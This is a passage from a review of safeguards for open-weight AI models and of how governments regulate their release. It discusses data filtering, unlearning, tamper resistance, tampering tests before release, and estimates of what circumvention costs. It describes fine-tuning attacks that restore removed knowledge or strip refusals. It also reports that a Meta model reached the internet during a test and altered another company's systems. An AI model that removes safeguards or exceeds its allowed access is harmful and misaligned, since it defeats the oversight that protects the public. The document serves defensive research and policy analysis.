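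Rathi and Radford also tested resistance to tampering by measuring how much fine-tuning it took to bring each model's grasp of medical text back to the unfiltered level. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method. Undoing document filtering, the kind that O'Brien's team used, took only 1.5 times as much as undoing RMU. The large advantage of document filtering in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore not be general, though the two studies don't directly contradict each other because they used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures.

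The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging, but larger models also needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to close it. The models tested had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, so even the largest was more than a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

After refusal training, the token-filtered models declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they still answered ordinary ones. This counters the worry that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford think the models could learn this because they can easily tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model generalised badly and refused many harmless requests too. Learning to refuse is a minor benefit for open-weight models, since users can strip the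 refusals, but it helps protect people who aren't trying to misuse anything.

Another drawback of filtering is that it produces one model with one fixed set of gaps. A developer that wants a version with virology for vetted laboratories and a version without it for everyone else must train twice. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method that needs only one training run. The researchers, at Anthropic and the company AE Studio, add neurons (the network's small computing units) to every layer of the model and divide them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the text is about virology, training updates only the virology module and leaves the general-purpose weights frozen. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

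One training run with four such modules, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, gave 16 possible models. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. It also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with a small amount of fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

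GRAM could suit open-weight developers well because they could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and offer the full model only through a service they control. This might make them more willing to remove a lot of knowledge from the published version. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it will. The experiments measured how well the models predict text rather than what they can do. Because the published version is roughly equivalent to a filtered model, the retrieval problem presumably remains.

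### Where filtering works

Results so far suggest that filtering works best when it removes whole technical fields. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing an entire area of science or engineering can create a durable safeguard, but that filtering out simple tendencies or niche scientific topics does not.

Removing a tendency, such as using toxic language, is different from removing knowledge. Two other research groups trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, then gave them safety training. Both found that these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak with clever prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. They proposed that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on one group's models and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently better at resisting fine-tuning. A prompt with a few examples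 of the unwanted behaviour could also make the filtered models produce it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need any particular fact to insult someone or agree to help with a harmful request. It can put an insult together from ordinary words, but a laboratory technique is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents from the training data can keep the model from learning it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence well. It implies that filtering can't stop a model from agreeing to help with something harmful and can at most make the model do the job badly.

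Niche topics are also hard to remove, because a model trained on everything around the topic may need to learn very little to fill the gap. The evidence comes largely from models trained on DNA and protein sequences, which are the subject of Wei, Siegel and Henderson's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. A broader filter avoids this problem but removes more legitimate science.

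Cybersecurity is technical, but its dangerous knowledge may not be separable from the rest, as it is in parts of biology, because attackers and defenders both need to program and need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and Moonshot's modest result suggests that the two may be hard to separate. Image generators raise the same difficulty because they can combine things they learned separately. Filtering sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 did not prevent users from adding them back.

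### Can a capable model work out what is missing?

People first discovered every dangerous technique by starting from more general knowledge. A model with the same general knowledge and good enough reasoning could in principle repeat the discovery. A reader who replied to O'Brien's first post on the study gave the example of a model that has never read how to build a bomb. A user might still ask it for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second, and the model might get there from physics and chemistry, helped by whatever traces remain in news reports, novels and engineering texts. On this view, developers would have to remove the underlying science or the ability to reason, and either would ruin the model for most other purposes.

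There is some evidence that models can reconstruct knowledge from fragments in their training data. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which models inferred general facts this way. GPT-2 is another case, although its training data did contain a small amount of French. The gpt-oss result could also reflect reconstruction, but a leaky filter would explain it equally well.

However, the filtered models in O'Brien's study didn't reconstruct the missing biology, and filtering had a larger effect on larger models in both the token-filtering and the GRAM experiments. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because those models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and modest abilities, and nobody would expect them to make discoveries. The same reader conceded in 2025 that language models had been poor at innovation so far. But by July 2026 the Singapore Consensus reported that models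 had surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, so weak reasoning is no longer much of a safeguard.

A model can probably reconstruct some kinds of removed knowledge more easily than others. Biologists found out by experiment whether a particular virus can carry genes into cells that aren't dividing. A model can guess the answer from related results, but it can't be sure without a laboratory or the original paper. By contrast, a flaw in a program follows from the code, so a model that has the code can check its guesses by running the program. If this is right, reconstruction should undermine the filtering of cyberattack knowledge sooner than the filtering of biological knowledge.

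A direct test would involve asking a filtered frontier model for the missing knowledge indirectly, giving it plenty of time to reason and withholding search tools. None of the experiments above did this. Even if the model failed to produce the knowledge, a model that can find the original papers could still get it from them.

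## What do further technical safeguards add, and for how long?

After a subject is filtered out of the training data, an attacker can still fine-tune the model on it or give the model documents about it. Most of the additional safeguards researchers have tried add little protection against fine-tuning. Training a model against a subject during pretraining adds more, but only small experiments support this so far. The price of undoing any safeguard also falls every year.

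### Unlearning and training against tampering

RMU, the unlearning method that researchers most often use for comparison, pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards a random pattern while holding it steady on ordinary text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Rathi and Radford's RMU models were initially much worse at medical text than their filtered models, but lost most of that handicap almost as soon as fine-tuning began. RMU also weakened faster than filtering as the models grew. A model's apparent lack of knowledge at release is therefore a poor guide to how long the safeguard will last.

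Other methods, of which TAR is the best known, prepare the model for attacks during training. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, sees which changes bring the harmful behaviour back, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack works less well. Casper and colleagues point out that these methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

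Defenders often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the most that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. A step usually uses several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still a reason to distrust defenders' own numbers. Defenders choose which attacks and settings to test, while an attacker can keep trying others until something works.

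In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested defences more as an attacker would. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences built in, to nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. All 21 models ended above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests. The TAR defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored only 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 without it. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

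The defences did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful material making up 2% of the data. A defence called Booster, once tuned, cut the harmful score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. This could help a company that fine-tunes on its own documents and doesn't notice a few bad ones. Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing, not whether missing knowledge stays missing.

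### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistance methods might work better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this, again with medicine as the harmless stand-in. They ranked the training documents by medical content and filtered out the top 20%. They then put the most medical of the discarded documents to use as negative examples. For every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on medical text. In simplified form:

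ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × ∇L(ordinary text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + mη × ∇L(medical text)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its prediction error, and ∇L is the direction of change that would increase that error fastest. The step size is η, and m sets the strength of the suppression. An ordinary step improves the model's predictions, while a suppression step worsens its predictions of medical text. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six more elaborate ways to suppress the subject, but this simple one gave the best trade-off.

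They then counted how much medical text it took to fine-tune each model until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13m tokens | 0.17m | 0.16m | 0.39m |
| 224 million | 0.12m | 0.17m | 0.18m | 0.47m |
| 521 million | 0.12m | 0.16m | 0.18m | 1.58m |
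| 1.03 billion | 0.10m | 0.15m | 0.23m | 2.09m |

When unlearning was added to filtering, the attacker needed between a third and a half more text. With suppression, the attacker needed three times as much text for the smallest model and twenty times as much for the largest. Suppression did little damage to the models' performance on general text and some damage to their performance on biology.

Even with this twentyfold increase, however, the attack needs little data. Two million tokens is roughly the length of twenty novels, or 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and one high-end chip could process them in about a minute. When Glarou and Jaggi let the attack run longer, the suppressed model's results on medical exams converged with those of the token-filtered model. They trained each model only once, and had to use milder suppression on the largest one. Nobody has yet tried the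 method on a dangerous subject or on a model large enough to be useful for one.

### How far to trust the step counts

A newer result casts doubt on the number of fine-tuning steps as a measure of tamper resistance, including for filtered models. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on questions from the WMDP biology test, with a budget of 293 steps. The unfiltered model scored 68.9% on the questions it trained on, and the filtered model scored 58.5%. With a trivial addition to the attack, the filtered model scored 69.3%.

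Rosati and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. On questions held back from training, the addition raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still short of the unfiltered model's 60.0%, and with only three runs of each it is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is real. The runs were also far shorter than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used. But the result does show that the number of steps needed for relearning depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. Rosati and colleagues also prove that no measure of how much information a released model holds can guarantee, on its own, that relearning will be slow. Their proof includes a toy model that holds no information about its target and learns it in a single step.

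### Circuit breaking and false beliefs

Circuit breaking covers part of what filtering misses, because it hinders someone who supplies the right papers in a prompt. It fails if that person also fine-tunes the model, and Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that withstands the combination. They also know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject gets less out of a web search than one that has it. It might, since human novices search less effectively than experts.

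Planting false beliefs in a model has a different appeal, because an attacker will notice a gap in its knowledge but may not notice an error. O'Brien and colleagues found no benefit from planting them at scale. Other researchers have edited the weights that encode a fact, or fine-tuned models on false statements. Casper and colleagues report that such edits often fail to generalise, interfere with other safeguards and spill over into related beliefs. Honest scientists would presumably get the same wrong answers as attackers, so it would be hard to persuade people to use such a model.

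### Tracing models after release

Tools for tracing a model can show which model somebody misused and where its descendants have gone, but they don't prevent misuse by themselves. Casper and colleagues describe several kinds. A watermark in the weights is a hidden signature, either an unusual behaviour or a pattern in the weights' values. Current content watermarks, which mark a model's output, can become undetectable after routine changes to the model such as fine-tuning, compression or merging. Lineage tracing needs no advance preparation, because it estimates whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights. Each comparison takes little computation, but tracing the lineage of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of them, and the methods work poorly on models with several parents.

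A platform may not need the whole tree. It could check the roughly 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all downloads against twenty risky base models with under 900,000 comparisons. This could help it find copies of a model it had already decided to remove, and help researchers measure how much misuse starts from safeguarded models.

Cryptographic proof of training would let a developer show that it had left certain data out of training without revealing the data it used. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters currently requires far too much computation, and Casper and colleagues expect the technique to be useful only in niche applications.

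### Tampering with a model before release

Since someone will fine-tune an open-weight model for harm sooner or later, the developer can do it first and measure the result. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It assumed a skilled attacker who had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers removed almost all of the model's refusals without harming its abilities, then fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks.

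The question was whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss would reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely improved its performance, and every version failed every simulated network attack unless it got hints. By extrapolation, the model would have needed 367 tries to reach 75% on professional-level hacking puzzles.

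OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release.

A test like this reduces harm only by informing the decision about whether and how to release the weights. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI could have delayed the release, filtered out more training data, or kept the weights private. OpenAI published the weights, and the test did not make them harder to misuse. The scores may also understate what later attackers could achieve, since an attacker in 2028 will have better methods to use on the same weights. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training dataset was small, that their tools were simple, and that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out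 might have raised the scores.

Wallace and colleagues also found that on most biology tests another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss added little. Because many small additions can add up, they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. We also can't infer anything from the reassuring cyber results about Kimi K3.1 Pro or the other much stronger open models of late 2026.

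### What it costs to undo a safeguard

Step counts say little about who can afford an attack. A back-of-the-envelope model from July 2026 turns them into dollars:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

C is the circumvention cost for a model with N parameters, C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and the exponent k describes how quickly the cost rises with size. The starting point is the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which cost an estimated $200 (34 chip-hours at roughly $6 each) at about 7 billion parameters.

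To keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, it has to be at least $10,000 × r³ today, where r is the factor by which computing gets cheaper each year. Hardware alone improves about 1.4-fold a year per dollar, which gives $27,000, or 137 times the starting cost. A model with 70 billion parameters is ten times the starting size, so 10^k must equal 137, and k must be about 2.1. At 700 billion parameters, 100^k must equal 137, so k need only be 1.07.

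Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. The research group Epoch AI estimates this gain at about threefold a year, or 4.2-fold when combined with hardware improvements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates it at about sixfold a year, or 8.4-fold with hardware included.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost needed today | k at 70 billion | k at 700 billion | k at 3 trillion |
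|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware only) | $27,000 | 2.14 | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| 4.2-fold | $740,000 | 3.57 | 1.78 | 1.36 |
| 8.4-fold | $5.9 million | 4.47 | 2.24 | 1.70 |

Nobody has measured k for large models, but there is some evidence from small ones. The computing needed per token grows in proportion to a model's size, so if the attacker needs the same amount of text at every size, k is 1. If the attacker needs a fixed share of the original training, k is 2, because researchers usually train a model twice as large on twice as much text. Rathi and Radford found that this share falls as models grow, which puts k below 2 for every method they tested. The figures from Glarou and Jaggi imply a k of about 0.9 for filtering and 1.8 for suppression.

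On these estimates, no method protects a 70-billion-parameter model for three years, even at the slowest rate. For filtering with k at 0.9, the cost today would be about $1,600 at 70 billion parameters, $13,000 at 700 billion and $47,000 at 3 trillion, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. For the 3-trillion-parameter model, the cost would stay above $10,000 for between four and five years if only hardware improved, about 13 months at the 4.2-fold rate, and 9 months at the 8.4-fold rate. The estimates for that model extrapolate about 3,000-fold from results on models of a billion parameters or less, so they are closer to an illustration than a forecast.

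### Is $200 the right starting point?

The $200 figure may be too low. The attack did not fully restore the removed knowledge, so a complete recovery would cost more. The test also used exam questions, and a model that passes the exam may still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. The $200 covers only computing, but a real attacker also has to collect good training material and know how to fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues note that even attacks of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether finding the data is a serious obstacle. Skill is becoming less of an obstacle because AI agents can now do much of the engineering.

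The cost estimate may also be too high, since Rosati and colleagues closed much of the gap between filtered and unfiltered models at almost no cost. Anyone who can download a copy with the safeguards already removed pays almost nothing.

The faster rates probably overstate how quickly the cost of removing a safeguard from an existing model falls. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, but they don't shrink a model that is already public. The cost of fine-tuning that model on each token falls only as hardware gets cheaper, though attackers could also lower the total cost by finding ways to fine-tune with less text.

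Those rates do apply to training a new model. A safeguard can't raise an attacker's costs above the cost of training an equally capable model from scratch, because the attacker would then train one instead. The limit is probably lower, since the attacker could skip most of the training data that a general model needs. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences with 40 billion parameters, cost an estimated $10 million to train. The cost of matching it would fall below $100,000 in about fourteen years with hardware progress alone, a little over three years at the rate of 4.2-fold a year, and just over two years at 8.4-fold.

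The chosen figure of $10,000 would deter a bored teenager, but it might do little to deter someone who can pay for laboratory equipment and materials.

### Buying time

Temporary safeguards can still be useful. Their defenders argue that they only have to last until other protections are in place. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, made a version of this argument in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between an ability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to almost everyone. In this view, society can't stop the spread, but it can use that period to prepare.

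In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling who has an AI capability gets harder as more developers acquire it, so society should also reduce the damage it does once it is widespread. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For AI-written scams, that could mean punishing scammers, filtering their emails and refunding their victims. Bengio and colleagues also treat society's resilience as the last layer of defence, behind safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring. Wallace and colleagues end their study of gpt-oss by calling for investment in that resilience.

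The cost model gives a rough estimate of how much longer better safeguards could protect a model. Suppression made removal twenty times more expensive in the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained. When removal already costs more than an attacker can pay, an increase of that size adds about nine years of protection if costs fall 1.4-fold a year, two years if they fall 4.2-fold, and about 17 months if they fall 8.4-fold. If the attacker can still afford removal after the increase, it adds no protection against them. For example, raising the cost from $200 to $4,000 doesn't stop someone with $10,000.

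Whether such a delay is long enough depends on the defence. A software company may be able to fix a known flaw in days, while a country needs years to stockpile protective equipment or build vaccine plants. A delay also does no good if nobody uses it to prepare, and a safeguard that looks permanent could make governments act less quickly.

Competing models end a safeguard's benefit sooner than falling costs do. Suppose Moonshot had removed some ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro so thoroughly that no one could restore it, and Amazon had removed nothing from Ergo. The two models are 84 days apart on the index Raschka used. If open models keep advancing at the pace of the closed ones, an unprotected model as capable as K3.1 Pro would arrive in about three months, and an attacker could wait for it.

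## Do developers use safeguards, and can governments require them or limit release?

Few open-weight developers report using the safeguards described so far. Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released a language model in 2025. They read the documentation for each one's most popular model family, looking for five kinds of safeguard.

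| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Safety-related curation of training data | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of what the model can do after tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Tools for tracing the model | 0 |

Even the six mentions of data curation are mostly brief. Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 have one to three sentences on it, three other families have a paragraph each, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 has a section. Some of these passages describe safety training late in the process rather than filtering of the pretraining text, which withstood tampering in *Deep Ignorance*. The only tampering test is OpenAI's attack on its own gpt-oss.

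Developers that don't mention these techniques may still use them, or effective methods may not exist yet, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. The second explanation is easy to believe for tamper-resistant training, because the published defences did badly in *TamperBench*. The count also leaves out the separate filter models that several developers publish.

At least one company, Moonshot, has since done more. It reported removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it hosted the model for twelve days before publishing the weights, so that release would count in two rows of the table. GLM-4.5, an ancestor of Z.ai's current GLM-5.3, did not count in any row.

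Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this works unevenly even before anyone tampers with a model. In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each prompt was a plainly worded request for help with terrorist activity, tried only once. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would return. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they gave a warning followed by the content. Changing only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, raised the share of requests the models complied with from 17% to 42%.

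Two of the 27 were versions that someone had deliberately stripped of refusals. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but two models can't explain most of the failures. The models ranked safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, so neither group was consistently safer than the other. The test was a pilot that covered only four closed models and 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, but it suggests that many developers could make refusals much better if they tried. Requiring better refusals would help against casual misuse but would do little to stop people who download a stripped copy.

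### Why companies do little on their own

A developer that filters its training data pays for the filtering and risks a weaker model. Most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise be victims of misuse, not to its customers. Buyers compare models by price and benchmark scores, and they can't easily tell whether a model lacks dangerous biological knowledge. A company that tests its model by tampering with it may also find a problem it would rather not have on record.

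Casper and colleagues think private incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models are currently limited. They say the research is a risky investment because any technical safeguard resists only some amount of tampering. Outside researchers can't fully make up for this, because some major developers don't reliably promise to spare good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and some hinder them with legal or technical obstacles.

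Publishing weights, by contrast, has a clear commercial reward. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a product director at Z.ai who said that Chinese companies need to be open for now if they want people to use their models. A company in that position loses users if it delays a release while its rivals don't.

Developers' voluntary commitments have been uneven. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't commit the company to publishing one. Mistral had a framework for moderating user inputs but none for testing models for dangerous abilities. One company could therefore release a model that another would have judged too dangerous.

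Developers have some reasons to be careful, such as avoiding a scandal and the harsh laws that might follow. These reasons probably matter most to large companies with other products to protect.

### Releasing a model in steps

In a staged release, a developer might first give a few testers access to the model, then offer it to users of its own service, and only then allow downloads. Before that last step, the developer can see how people try to misuse the model, and outside experts can test it.

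Hosting a model before releasing its weights reduces harm only if the developer is willing to act on what it learns. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users in mid-July 2026, having already promised to release the weights on 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the hosted version and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits. Moonshot released the weights on the promised date. A short delay is weak evidence of caution, because hosting a model exclusively for a week or two also makes commercial sense.

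Twelve days may also be too short. Meta made its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 available to developers on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, 27 days later, it disclosed that during a cybersecurity test the model had got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. If Meta had released the weights on Moonshot's timetable, they would have been public for two weeks by then. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, raises the case because Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version.

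Technical methods could give developers options between hosting a model and publishing it. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model so that some of its layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's servers. Users get some of the privacy and control of a local model, while the developer can still cut off access. But the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how much of a large model a developer would have to hide. Another option ties a model to particular secure hardware. A third publishes the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current systems can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

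Staged release usually ends with everyone having the weights, whereas tiered release can keep a model restricted indefinitely. Tiered release would therefore prevent more harm than a short delay, but it puts a greater burden on the developer, and a company that adopts it alone gives its rivals an advantage. This competitive disadvantage is a good argument for having governments set the rules.

### Rules that already apply

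As of early December 2026, governments have a mixture of binding law, voluntary review, drafts and threats.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Status | What it could do about a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | In force | Require testing and risk reduction |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers of frontier models | Enacted | Require disclosure and incident reports |
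| US federal review | Frontier developers, apparently excluding open weights | Running, voluntary | Delay or narrow a launch |
| Chinese export controls | Exporters of 23 AI technologies | Draft, with advance registration meanwhile | Require a licence |
| US sanctions on Chinese developers | Companies such as Moonshot | Threatened in July | Cut off American suppliers |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Developers of frontier models | Proposed | Block dangerous models |

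Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open-source models from the first two duties if their weights are public and their licence lets anyone use, modify and share them. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because it requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

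The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it plans to publish the weights. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Its examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and holding back the weights at first. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code concentrates on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

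The 10^25 threshold misses some strong models. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, gives 32 billion parameters in use for each token and 15.5 trillion tokens of training text. A standard rule of thumb gives:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens = 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is under a third of the threshold. As algorithms improve, more capable models will fall below it each year. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to choose to do so, preferably before the weights are released.

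The Act also does little about people who modify a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly don't apply to people who do it, though other laws may.

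It is too early to tell how much misuse these duties prevent, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws could fill many of the gaps that Casper and colleagues found in developers' documents, which would at least let outsiders compare what companies do. It is less clear how a state would enforce them against a Chinese company whose only activity there was uploading model files.

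Lawmakers can also exclude open-weight developers by accident if they limit a law to developers with high revenue, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is when its developer gives it away. A federal draft called the Great American AI Act would cover only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws use revenue only to identify "large" developers, who have extra duties.

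### The American review and its gap

The US government has shown that it can stop a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Later that summer OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

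An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release. Little about the programme is public, but according to MacCarthy it apparently leaves out open-weight models. He calls the review voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to cooperate has to worry about export controls. On his account, the government is putting pressure only on developers of closed models, which can still be withdrawn after release.

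MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models, and the campaign defended open models in general. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the same weeks, compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Anthropic, accused of wanting a ban, said it had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models shouldn't escape testing as a result. He is right, because a review before release is the last point at which any government can affect every copy.

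### Threats against Chinese developers

In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions on Chinese AI companies were "on the table", along with additions to the Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply anyone on that list. The complaint was about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A White House official had accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale.

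Sanctions might slow a company's next model by making chips and services harder to get, but they wouldn't affect weights that are already public. They are also poorly suited to preventing misuse, because a developer accused of distillation would face the same penalty whether or not it had filtered its training data. Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open models, partly because American companies find them useful for cybersecurity work.

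In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that controlled the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights, as the forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

### China's draft controls

China's government may matter most here, because Chinese companies make most of the popular open-weight models and many American ones are adapted from them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

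China may be moving away from its long-standing support for open-weight models. In July 2026, its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The most restrictive option discussed was barring public release. On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which CNAS sees as a possible sign of this shift.

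The draft is milder than a ban. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

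The exemption for public technology makes sense, since no licence can recall a published model. How the ministry would treat future models matters more. The simplified licence could be a formality, or it could become a review in which officials ask what a model can do after tampering. So far the draft hasn't stopped releases of strong models. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the ministry proposed the controls.

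### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally, and would make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

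Their comparison doesn't single out open-weight models. Neither does *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act from Representative Sara Jacobs's office. What the bills could achieve depends on whether they apply before or after a model is released. Approval before release, or a test inside the company, works as well for an open model as for a closed one if publishing weights counts as release and the test includes tampering. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a dangerous model would be far weaker against an open one, because an order to the developer wouldn't apply to anyone who already had a copy.

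Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into effect. Moonshot released K3 and K3.1 Pro about three months apart, and at that pace it would publish six more models in the meantime.

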